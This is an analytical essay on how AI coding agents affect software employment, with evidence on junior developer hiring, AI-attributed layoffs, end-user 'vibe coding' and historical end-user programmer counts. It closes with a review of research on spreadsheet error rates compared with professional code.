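Software developers are in the most exposed group, and employment fell more steeply among the young ones. In a January 2026 presentation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed that the number of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 per cent between late 2022 and September 2025. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates these figures every month, still reported large declines for this age group, along with modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth among older ones.

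Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused any of this. They give several reasons for caution:

- **Earlier trends.** The most exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and had been losing ground since 2020. By late 2022 the boom had fully unwound, so it can't explain the further decline, but something other than AI could have.
- **Education.** The most exposed occupations employ more graduates. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed groups, the gap for young workers is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. That could mean that graduates are struggling for some other reason, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.
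- **Other data.** From 2022 to 2024 the same gap was 13 points at ADP's clients and only 2 points in a large national survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, which presumably include many software jobs.

Economists have suggested interest rates as a rival explanation, since rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Their results hardly change when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

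The timing still makes it hard to attribute the decline to agents. With the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, when most companies did not yet have agents. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks that earlier declines probably had other causes. The gap for young workers also remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations, so tools for writing code can't be the whole explanation.

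The researchers did find that young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tend to hand over tasks completely instead of working on them with the model. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often users do each. The finding suggests that agents, which are designed to take over whole tasks, could reduce young workers' employment, but the researchers compared occupations, not firms with and without agents.

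### How many developers there are

The number of developers has kept growing. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. The government's survey of employers counted only 1.69 million in May 2025. Bessen's figure probably comes from a survey of households, which also counts the self-employed and relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs.

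Bessen's explanation is that demand for software is elastic. Output per developer, adjusted for prices, rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, but total output rose even more, so employers needed more developers. He estimates that output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and 6 per cent a year afterwards, though he calls the recent figures only suggestive. He accepts that demand might one day stop growing fast enough to add jobs, as it did in textiles. In the 19th century machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make cloth, but textile employment grew because people bought so much more of it. By the middle of the 20th century people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further price cuts no longer created jobs.

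Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, are less optimistic in *AI and Coder Employment*. They looked at everyone in the US whose occupation involves a lot of programming, about 5.8 million people. Employment in this group grew by nearly 5 per cent a year before ChatGPT and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since.

Some of the slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders were struggling. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if their share of each industry's workforce had stayed the same, and compared the actual number with that. On this measure, growth has been about 3 percentage points a year lower since ChatGPT than before it. Over three years that comes to roughly half a million jobs:

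5.8 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 0.5 million

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs. Many of those people probably found other work, and some may write code in occupations that didn't previously involve it. The estimate also depends on how a coder is defined. When the researchers broadened or narrowed their definition, the effect was usually still negative but often no longer statistically significant. One test dated the change in trend to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although the gap didn't widen substantially until mid-2024.

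Bessen's figures imply growth of more than 5 per cent a year for software developers, but developers are only part of Crane and Soto's group. At 1 per cent a year, the whole group would have gained around 190,000 jobs, less than half the 400,000 that Bessen reports for developers alone. If both are right, the other coding occupations lost about 200,000 jobs. Some of that loss could be due to changes in job titles, such as from computer programmer to software developer.

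### Job postings and hiring in late 2026

Job postings have partly recovered from the slump. According to Crane and Soto, openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had risen slightly by early 2026. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that US software listings were up 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles.

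Figures for technology companies are weaker. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025, but by only 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March. Technology companies may have become more cautious than other employers, which would explain why the two sources differ.

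Actual hiring looks worse than the postings. The number of software engineers hired by US companies has fallen every year since its peak of 239,000 in 2022, and was about 113,000 between May 2025 and April 2026. Rachitsky takes the gap between openings and hires as a sign that good engineers are getting harder to find. The gap could also come from employers posting more jobs that they don't seriously intend to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to do this.

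The number of developers could reach a record even as hiring halved because the total also depends on how many people leave, and the payroll data show that workers have been leaving their jobs less often. Less hiring and fewer departures favor people who already have a job and make it harder to find a first one, whether or not AI has anything to do with it.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

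Company announcements suggest that many people are already losing their jobs to AI. Between January and May 2026, employers cited AI for 87,714 announced job cuts in the United States, 22 per cent of the total. These figures, compiled by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas and reproduced by the software vendor Uvik, cover all kinds of work, not only software.

By contrast, employers in New York have almost never cited AI in official layoff notices. In March 2025 the state added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if AI played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, report that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only the coffee firm Nespresso had. Its layoffs affected 46 of the about 25,000 people covered by the state's notices, or 0.2 per cent.

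The two sources cover different employers, but that can hardly explain the difference between 22 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Companies have a reason to mention AI in public, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59 per cent of US hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble.

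They also examined individual cases. Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in April, shortly after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in various roles in its augmented-reality division, where one would not expect coding tools to replace people. When Intuit, which makes accounting software, cut about 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied that AI was the reason.

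New York's figures probably understate AI's role. Employers decide whether to tick the box, and the form covers only mass layoffs, so it misses smaller cuts and decisions not to hire. It may also miss cuts made because companies expect AI to do the work later. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, of more than 1,000 executives around the world, 21 per cent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had done so because of AI they were already using. The anticipatory cuts are real job losses, but they are weak evidence of what agents can do. If the expectations turn out to be wrong, some companies will have to hire again.

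### How this compares with the earlier waves

The table sets the main findings against what the earlier waves would lead one to expect.

| Expected from earlier waves | Evidence so far | Could a break look the same at this stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment holds steady or rises | Bessen: 2.5 million US developers, a record. Crane and Soto: coders' employment still growing, but much more slowly | Yes, because hiring falls well before the total does |
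| Fewer routine jobs | Raymond and Dillon: about 40% fewer junior engineers hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues: 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 | Yes, because beginners could simply be the first to go |
| Higher pay for the remaining experts | Crane and Soto: no visible change in coders' average pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues: little difference in base pay by age or exposure | Yes, because pay is slow to change |

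The record number of developers is weak evidence that coding agents are affecting jobs the way earlier tools did, though it is the evidence people cite most often. A firm can cut hiring by a third and still have more than 90 per cent of its engineers a year later, and most firms have not had agents for much longer than a year. Employment would have to stay high for several more years to be strong evidence against a break from the earlier pattern.

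The fall in junior jobs is more informative, partly because it was so fast. Most of the fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks came more than 20 years after VisiCalc, whereas the number of young developers fell by a fifth in under three years. Either AI tools are having an effect much sooner than spreadsheets did, or much of the fall in junior jobs has other causes.

This evidence also helps to choose between the explanations of what happened to clerks and accountants. Based on their theory of expertise, Autor and Thompson expected lower pay for junior engineers and possibly more junior jobs. So far there are fewer junior jobs, and base pay has grown slightly faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although that may be because companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid young developers. The number of juniors has fallen and the number of seniors has risen, as one would expect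 if AI mainly speeds up junior work and customers buy more software as it gets cheaper.

But that explanation requires firms to produce more software, and Chen and Stratton found no significant increase at the firms that adopted agents. Senior developers may instead be in demand because somebody has to check the code agents write. Raymond and Dillon suggest that experienced engineers now spend more time reviewing AI-generated code and do work they used to pass on to juniors.

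In the earlier waves, demand for more software helped to keep professionals employed, and better tools increased that demand by making software cheaper. If senior jobs now depend on checking agents' work, better agents could reduce the demand for senior staff. These two situations can't be distinguished using employment figures alone, but they could be using firms' records. If senior employment rises with the amount of finished software, the old pattern is probably continuing, but if it rises only with the time spent on review, it could fall once agents need less checking.

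## Who writes programs when programming gets easier?

When programming gets easier, many more people do a little of it, but only a few do a lot. In 2003 about 49 million Americans used spreadsheets or databases at work and about 13 million said they programmed, but fewer than 3 million were professional programmers. AI tools now let people make software without seeing any code. Most of what these people build still seems to be small and for their own use, though the evidence is limited.

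### Rebuilding the forecast of 55 million

The best-known forecast of who would write programs comes from Boehm, Clark and colleagues (1995), in *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*. They made it while updating COCOMO, a model for estimating the cost of software projects, to work out what kinds of project the model would have to cover. They expected users to develop most information-processing applications themselves, with spreadsheets, query systems and similar tools. They forecast that 55 million Americans would be doing end-user programming by 2005, alongside 2.75 million software professionals. They left end-user programming out of the cost model because programs that take hours or days to write hardly need one.

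To get their figure, they took the share of workers in each occupation who used a computer in 1989, adjusted it by judgement, and multiplied it by the number of people expected to work in that occupation in 2005. They published only two lines of the calculation:

- 10 per cent of 25 million service workers, or 2.5 million
- 40 per cent of 17 million people in marketing and sales, or 6.8 million

The other 45.7 million must have come from the remaining occupations. *Occupational employment projections* (Silvestri and Lukasiewicz, 1991), one of the sources for the calculation, projected that employment would grow by 24.6 million, or 20 per cent, between 1990 and 2005. That implies about 147 million jobs in 2005, the same total as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Releases New 1992-2005 Employment Projections* (1993). So the forecast amounts to 37 per cent of all jobs, about the same as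 the share of American workers who already used a computer at work in 1989.

*The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited* concludes that the forecast of 55 million end-user programmers actually counted computer users in businesses and assumed that the rate of computer use would not change.

The same method works with measured figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) reports a survey of about 60,000 households in October 2003. Of the 16.1 million sales workers, 59.7 per cent (9.6 million) used a computer at work. Of those users, 61 per cent (5.8 million) used spreadsheets or databases and 11.6 per cent (1.1 million) said they did programming. The table repeats this calculation for every group of occupations, in millions of people.

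| Occupations | Workers | Share using a computer | Computer users | Use spreadsheets or databases | Say they program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and finance | 19.6 | 80.8% | 15.8 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| Professional | 28.7 | 78.7% | 22.6 | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| Service | 21.9 | 27.5% | 6.0 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Sales | 16.1 | 59.7% | 9.6 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
| Office and administrative | 19.4 | 73.5% | 14.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
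| Farming, construction and repair | 15.0 | 26.4% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Production and transport | 18.2 | 26.0% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 138.8 | 55.5% | 77.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |

How accurate the forecast of 55 million was depends on which column it should match. It was much too low for computer users and more than four times too high for people who said they programmed. It was quite close for spreadsheet and database users, both in total and in the two published lines. This was partly luck, because Boehm and colleagues underestimated how many people would use computers but treated nearly every user as a programmer, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

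### How the count shrinks

*Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers* (Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers, 2005) forecast that 90 million Americans would use computers at work in 2012, over 55 million of them with spreadsheets or databases. Over 13 million would describe themselves as programmers, compared with an official projection of under 3 million professional programmers. The forecast replaced the undocumented judgements in Boehm's method with newer official data.

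The figure of 90 million was probably somewhat high. It is 54 per cent of the 165.3 million jobs that the Monthly Labor Review's *Employment by major occupational group* (2004) projected for 2012, but there were only 143.1 million jobs in 2010. With that many jobs, computer use would have had to rise from 54 to 63 per cent to reach 90 million.

Scaffidi and colleagues called the "over 55 million" spreadsheet and database users in this forecast only *potential* end-user programmers. The figure therefore doesn't confirm Boehm's number, though people easily confuse the two. The survey question was "Do you use spreadsheets or databases?", and someone who keeps a list of phone numbers in Excel would truthfully answer yes.

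A better definition would count people who write formulas or queries, like the payroll clerk with the overtime rule. The survey didn't include a question about that, and Ko and colleagues say only that "many" spreadsheet and database users write them. The 49.4 million users in 2003 would include about 25 million end-user programmers if half of them did, and about 10 million if only a fifth did.

The strictest count includes only people who answered yes to "Do you do programming?" It probably leaves out most people who write formulas, since few of them think of it as programming. It may also include some people the question wasn't meant to cover, such as factory workers who program machine tools. Even so, about 7.6 million of the 12.6 million people counted worked outside the professional occupations, including 1.7 million in office and administrative jobs.

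End-user programmers could outnumber professionals by about 20 to 1, using Boehm's figures, or by about 3 to 1, if we subtract the professionals from the 13 million self-described programmers in the 2012 forecast. Claims that amateurs vastly outnumber professionals usually rely on counts like Boehm's, but the count of self-described programmers is closer to what most people mean by writing programs.

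### How offices divided the work

Even people who do write formulas often start from somebody else's. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023), an essay that draws on research on spreadsheet use, describes formulas that become templates, spread across an organisation and stay in use for years. To reuse a program, people have to find a suitable one, judge whether it fits their problem and adapt it. Many get stuck at the last step because they don't understand the code well enough. They often turn to a "hallway expert", a colleague who knows both the software and the job.

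Suppose a colleague at another branch copies the payroll clerk's spreadsheet and changes the names and hourly rates but not the overtime formula. When the company introduces a higher rate for Sundays, the colleague and people at three other branches ask the clerk to update the formula. The clerk has become the local expert, and most of the others are only users. If forty branches come to depend on the spreadsheet, the IT department may decide it should be part of the payroll system, with proper tests and a backup.

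This is roughly what happened at Apex, the company in Rockart and Flannery's study, except that users there often resisted the last step.

The division of labour depended as much on what people knew as on how hard it was to write code. Burnett and Scaffidi point out in *End-User Development* that users' needs can change monthly or even daily. Professional developers can't meet all of these needs, because they know too little about each kind of work and their methods are too slow. Boehm and colleagues similarly expected end-user programmers to know their own field but little computer science, and the people who built operating systems and databases to know computer science but little about users' fields. Developers in between would need to know both, and training enough of them would be "a major national challenge".

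A program that other people use also has to handle things its author would never do. The clerk knows never to leave the hours blank, but someone at another branch may not know that.

If an AI tool can supply the computer science, a person who knows only their own work may no longer need the local expert. But somebody still has to work out what other users will do with the program, which was also a large part of the expert's job.

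### Professionals who stopped typing and people who never started

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to who makes software. If a company's ten engineers start directing agents that write 90 per cent of its code, the same ten people are still making its software. If the payroll clerk then gets an agent to write a short program for payslips, an eleventh person is making software, but AI's share of the company's code hardly changes.

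The two groups also tend to use different tools. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide by doctors who took up vibe coding early, recommends services such as Lovable and Replit for beginners. These run in a web browser and combine a chat window, the code and the running application. They also store data and put the finished application online. The guide considers coding agents such as Claude Code better suited to professional developers with large programs, and says that the best results require knowledge of software engineering.

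Company figures suggest that many people have at least tried these services. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) collects several. Replit reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has claimed that 75 per cent of users never write a line of code. Lovable says its users have created more than 10 million projects. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, passed one million users in 2025.

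If Replit's two figures describe the same people, about 30 million of its users have never written code there. That is more than twice the number of Americans who said they programmed at work in 2003. But Replit's users are all over the world, and the total presumably includes people who tried it once and never came back. A Lovable project could be a finished application or an abandoned first attempt, and one person can start dozens.

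Like Boehm's figures, these numbers count people who have access to a tool, and the number who make something useful with it must be a good deal smaller. Unlike the 2003 survey, they don't show what the users do for a living. Cursor's users are a different group, since the product displays the code and many of them are presumably professionals who used to type more of it themselves. Adding them to Replit's users would mix a change in how developers work with a change in who makes software.

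### Who is good at vibe coding

Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested which skills help people build software with AI when they never see the code. The participants were 100 students from two universities in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computer science course, had used AI for programming and had good English. In a 105-minute session, each student took a computer science test and a reasoning test, wrote a short essay, and made or changed three small web applications by typing instructions to an AI model.

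In the first of these tasks, students had to reproduce an application they had just tried. In the second, they had to add features to an existing one. In the third, they had to specify an application feature by feature, because it had no familiar purpose and they couldn't describe it briefly. The software hid the code, so students could judge the result only by using it. A grader who didn't know the students' other scores marked each feature.

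The average score was 45 per cent of the available marks. The table shows how strongly each skill correlated with the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Skill | Correlation with vibe-coding score | After allowing for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19, not statistically significant |
| Reasoning | 0.35 | – |

These effects are modest. A student whose computer science result was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 7 percentage points higher at vibe coding, and one with a similarly high writing result 5 to 6 points higher. Together, the two results explain about 21 per cent of the variation in vibe coding scores. Adding computer science to writing explains a further 12.5 percentage points of the variation, about twice as much as adding writing to computer science.

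Writing skill seems to help mainly by producing better prompts. A separate grader marked the students' prompts for clarity and organisation, and the marks correlated with the vibe-coding score more strongly (0.48) than any of the three tests did. Prompt quality accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and success. Thorgeirsson and colleagues had expected writing skill to matter most for the unfamiliar application, but found no sign of that.

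It is less obvious why computer science helps when the code is hidden. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it teaches students to break a problem into parts, or gives them vocabulary that makes their instructions more exact. Experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the link, because more frequent users of language models did slightly worse at vibe coding and no better or worse in computer science.

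The study can't show that teaching people computer science would make them better at vibe coding. The reasoning test was not very reliable, so the adjusted figures may understate how much of the result is due to general ability. All the students had already taken a programming course, so they could differ more from someone like the payroll clerk than from one another.

Several students ran out of time when they were close to a solution. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and newer agents can test and repair their own work, which may reduce the advantage of knowing computer science. The ability to say exactly what one wants should stay useful for longer, because agents still depend on the user's instructions.

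### A teacher's application

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an application for managing school trips made by Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest who had never developed software. Her co-author Christian Mancas, a database specialist, used to write the applications she needed. She made this one herself with Google AI Studio, which builds applications from written descriptions.

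Her description, in Romanian, set out the rules in detail. For example, a class has between 10 and 27 students, a student can belong to only one class in a year, and only students in the class going on a trip can register for it. She also asked for a list of students who had not paid by the day before. Google AI Studio took about seven minutes to build a web application in Romanian with a database of nine tables. It added example data with real Romanian schools and towns.

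Christian Mancas wrote an application by hand in about four hours. Testing a comparable one written by AI took him and another person more than 24 hours. Part of that time went to research for the paper, but the difference suggests that most of the work had moved from writing the program to checking it. They found several faults and began correcting them.

One case can't prove that "almost anybody can successfully vibe code", as Mancas and Mancas say this one does, and this teacher was far from a typical beginner. She was an experienced user of database applications and had just completed an online course in Google's AI tools, during which she made more than 20 other things with AI. Christian Mancas also added four technical requirements to her description, to reduce the risk of serious bugs, and tested the database design himself.

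The division of work still changed. The local expert, who used to write the whole program, contributed four requirements and an inspection. The teacher did the part that depended on knowing how school trips work, and she no longer had to explain it to a programmer first.

### Is the old pattern coming back?

In the earlier waves, end users wrote many small programs for themselves, and professionals wrote most of the large programs that many people shared. What people say they want from vibe coding fits that pattern. Ong and colleagues describe a "long tail" of software needs in medicine, each too specialised or too minor for a company to build a product around. One example is a web page that works out a schedule for a patient taking several medicines after an operation. They compare vibe coding to the arrival of the personal computer, when people made spreadsheets for family budgets and databases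 for small businesses.

They also want a similar division of labour. They think a clinician's own testing and judgement are the main safeguard needed for a personal tool that involves no patient data or clinical decisions. For a tool that a team uses, such as a scheduling tool, they want a second person to review the logic, a named person to be responsible for maintenance, and the hospital's IT or information governance team to know about it. They advise against using vibe coding alone for anything that could harm a patient if it failed. Promising prototypes could go on to formal development, as was supposed to happen at Apex.

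This is advice from enthusiasts and doesn't show what hospitals do. But among established developers on GitHub, AI tools increased the number of new projects more than the number of releases, which would also make sense if many of the extra programs were for private use.

The main reason to expect a different outcome is that sharing has become so easy. A clerk's spreadsheet reached other branches one copy at a time, and each new user gave somebody a chance to notice a problem. The school-trips application ran on the web from the start, and publishing it for several people to test at once took about three minutes. A program can now have hundreds of users before anyone decides it is more than a personal tool. If that happens often, there will be many more shared programs that no professional has looked at.

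Some small programs may no longer be written. Sarkar notes that end users often write a script to clean up one set of data and then throw the script away. An AI tool can clean the data directly, so nobody needs the script, but it is then harder to check what the tool did.

People are probably using AI coding agents to make the same kinds of programs they made with earlier tools, since most needs outside software companies are still small and specific. How those programs spread is less likely to follow the old pattern. Data on how many people use each program, and whether anyone still uses it a year later, would answer the question much better than counts of accounts and projects.

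### Who is the author when an agent writes everything?

The clerk clearly wrote the overtime formula, but if an agent writes every line of a payroll program, who programmed it depends on what programming is. Sarkar uses a definition from earlier research, in which a person programs by "specifying behaviour to occur at some future time" rather than by directly manipulating things they can see. By that definition, a clerk who tells an agent to pay time and a half for every hour above 40 in a week is programming, because the instruction determines what will happen to next month's timesheets. The agent only translates the clerk's instruction, as a compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions without becoming the program's author.

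However, unlike a compiler, an agent has to decide whatever the description leaves open, which can include how much people get paid. If the clerk asks only for "payslips with overtime", the agent has to choose whether overtime starts after 8 hours in a day or 40 in a week, and the clerk may never find out that there was a choice.

Both kinds of decision went into the school-trips application. The teacher is clearly the author of the rules for classes, trips and payments, but the AI made most of the other choices. She and her co-author deliberately gave only a vague description of one report, on visits to tourist attractions, to see what the AI would come up with. It chose to count the trips, students and schools for each attraction. It also added an unrequested column showing whether each student had paid.

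To compare agents with the earlier waves, it makes sense to count the people who specify what a program does. An accountant who asked a fourth-generation language for a list of customers counted as an end-user programmer even though the software worked out the steps. Counting whoever types the code would credit agents with most new programs and leave out the teacher, who did more of the thinking than many people who copied a colleague's spreadsheet. But someone who asks for "an app for school trips" and accepts whatever comes back has specified very little, and is more like a customer than a programmer.

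## How many errors did end-user programs contain?

People who build spreadsheets make mistakes in a few per cent of the cells they fill in, and professional programmers make mistakes in about the same share of their lines of code. Professionals then find and fix most of their mistakes, but end users mostly don't look for theirs, so most large spreadsheets probably contain at least one error. Many of these errors don't change any important number.

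Nearly all the evidence is about spreadsheets. There seem to be no comparable measurements for programs that end users made in Visual Basic or with low-code tools.

### Errors in the laboratory

Raymond Panko, a researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected most of the studies of spreadsheet errors. These studies usually report a *cell error rate*, the share of a spreadsheet's formula cells with errors, though some count all cells. A cell that is wrong only because it refers to another wrong cell normally isn't counted as an error.

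*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which a total of 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets from written problems. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could find every error. On average, 3.9 per cent of cells were wrong.

Even a lower error rate can leave mistakes in many spreadsheets. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko asked 72 business students to prepare a bid for building a wall, a deliberately simple task. Only 1.7 per cent of their cells were wrong, but 38 per cent of their spreadsheets contained an error. In one experiment with this task, crews of two were to work three eight-hour days, for a total of 48 hours of labour. About half of the errors were omissions, nearly all of them of the number of workers, days or hours. A student who forgot that there were two workers would have charged for only 24 hours.

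Experience may reduce errors, but the evidence is thin. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gives error rates on the wall task of 2.2 per cent for undergraduates, 2.1 per cent for MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets, and 1.1 per cent for MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

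### Errors in working spreadsheets

Field audits examine spreadsheets that organisations use. Auditors have no list of right answers, so they look for errors by inspection and probably miss some. Even so, four audits from 1997 to 2000 found errors in 49 of 54 spreadsheets, or 91 per cent. Two accounting firms audited most of the 54 and counted only serious errors. One of them, Coopers & Lybrand, called a spreadsheet wrong only if a result was off by at least 5 per cent.

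The share of spreadsheets with errors depends heavily on which audits are included. It fell to 24 per cent when Panko added three earlier audits. Most of the extra spreadsheets had been submitted with British tax returns, and the tax authority had counted only errors that meant more tax was due. Panko gives more weight to the later audits because they generally used better methods. The 2016 summary leaves out the tax spreadsheets and adds 30 models for financing large projects. Of the 85 spreadsheets it covers, 94 per cent had errors.

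### From cells to whole spreadsheets

Simple arithmetic explains how so many spreadsheets can be wrong when so few cells are. Suppose that each formula cell has a probability *c* of containing an error, and that an error in one cell doesn't make an error in another more likely. A spreadsheet with *n* formula cells is then free of errors with probability

(1 − *c*)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of cells contain errors, the chance that all the cells in a 100-cell spreadsheet are correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so about 87 per cent of such spreadsheets would contain at least one error. The table gives the share for other sizes and error rates.

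| Cell error rate | 25 cells | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The formula works well for the wall task. The students made 0.4 errors per spreadsheet, which at an error rate of 1.7 per cent per cell implies about 24 cells each. The formula predicts that 34 per cent of spreadsheets that size will contain an error, and 38 per cent did.

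It is harder to predict whether a larger spreadsheet contains an error, because most of its formulas are copies. Suppose the payroll clerk writes the overtime formula once, with a 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and copies it down the column for 100 employees without adding any mistakes. The chance that the spreadsheet contains an error is then 2 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if the clerk had written all 100 formulas independently. But if the original is wrong, so are all 100 cells. The average cell error rate is 2 per cent either way.

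Counting different formulas therefore makes more sense. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined 50 working spreadsheets. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, but only 105 or 193 different ones, depending on which software counted them. If 1 per cent of different formulas were wrong, between 65 and 86 per cent of spreadsheets that size would contain an error.

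Errors also cluster, because some people and firms are more careful than others. Suppose half of all 100-cell spreadsheets come from careful people with an error rate of 0.2 per cent, and half from careless people with a rate of 3.8 per cent. The average rate is still 2 per cent, but only 58 per cent of the spreadsheets contain an error.

These figures are for an error anywhere in the spreadsheet. An error makes the final result wrong only if the result depends on the cell containing it, as in a long chain of calculations.

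### Why professional software ends up with fewer errors

To compare spreadsheets with professional software, Panko used records of about 10,000 code inspections in industry. In a code inspection, several programmers read part of a program line by line to look for mistakes. In four large sets of inspections, programmers found errors in 1.9 to 3.7 per cent of lines.

The comparison is rough because a line of code is not equivalent to a spreadsheet cell. It may also understate the professionals' error rates. Teams of inspectors typically find only 60 to 80 per cent of the errors in code, so the true rates were perhaps 2.4 to 6.2 per cent, whereas researchers can find every error in a laboratory spreadsheet. The comparison provides no evidence that amateurs make many more mistakes than professionals when they first write something.

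Professionals do much more to find and fix their mistakes. In a study of 84 software projects, testing took 27 to 34 per cent of development resources. After several stages of testing, errors remain in about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of lines. In a program of 100 lines, reducing the error rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent reduces the chance of at least one error from 87 to 18 per cent.

By contrast, studies since the 1980s have found that people rarely inspect spreadsheets in detail. Developers in one unpublished study said they spent "so much time" testing. When the interviewers asked if that meant 20 to 40 per cent of their time, the developers typically replied that this would be crazy.

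People don't test partly because they expect to find no errors. In an experiment that Panko describes, students who had just built a spreadsheet put the chance that they had made an error at 18 per cent on average, but 86 per cent had made one. When asked in class whether they thought they were among the successful 14 per cent, well over half raised their hands. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2008) describes how a whole organisation can make the same mistake. If it doesn't test its spreadsheets, it never learns how many errors they contain, and so sees no need to test them.

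People who check spreadsheets miss many of the errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, reviewers found 60 per cent of the errors on average. Professionals do somewhat better than students. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), professionals corrected 72 per cent of the planted errors and students corrected 58 per cent. Some kinds of error are much harder to spot than others. In another experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 planted errors. Seven of the errors were each found by fewer than 40 per cent of participants, and three of those seven were each found by fewer than 10 per cent.

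In an experiment by Panko, reviewers working alone found 63 per cent of errors and teams of three found 83 per cent. A team would have found 95 per cent (1 − 0.37³) if its members had missed errors independently. Presumably the errors that one person misses tend to be hard for others too.

### How reliable are the audit figures?

In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) agree that errors are common but argue that nobody can say how common. They examined seven audits whose results Panko had averaged in an earlier summary. Three were unpublished, and most included little or no information about what counted as an error or how the auditors had looked for errors. One audit reported 1,832 cells with errors, but only 241 of them had quantitative errors, which produce a wrong number.

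That earlier summary gave an average cell error rate of 5.2 per cent for 43 working spreadsheets. Thirty of these were the project-finance models, which had a rate of 6.9 per cent. But the 6.9 per cent included every formula about which the auditors had raised an issue, whether or not it turned out to be wrong. The auditors were also looking at first versions, which went through an average of six revisions before they were complete. Without these 30 models, the average error rate falls to 1.3 per cent, but the share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94 to 91 per cent.

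Powell and colleagues also point out that researchers rarely describe the spreadsheets they examined, so the results could be biased in either direction. A firm might pay for an audit because a spreadsheet is important, in which case its author was probably careful, or because somebody already suspects that it is wrong.

Their own audit of 50 spreadsheets found errors in 47 of them and in 1.79 per cent of all formula cells. It found 483 separate mistakes, each affecting ten cells on average. However, they also counted numbers typed directly into formulas as errors, a practice that is risky but often gives the right answer. The clerk's overtime formula contains 40 and 1.5, so an auditor might have marked it as an error even though it calculates everyone's pay correctly. Without this category, the cell error rate is about 1 per cent.

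Panko objects that these auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet. More thorough inspections, which took about a week each, found error rates of 1.2 to 2.5 per cent. A fair estimate for working spreadsheets therefore seems to be 1 to 2.5 per cent, though the true figure could be higher because no inspection finds every error.

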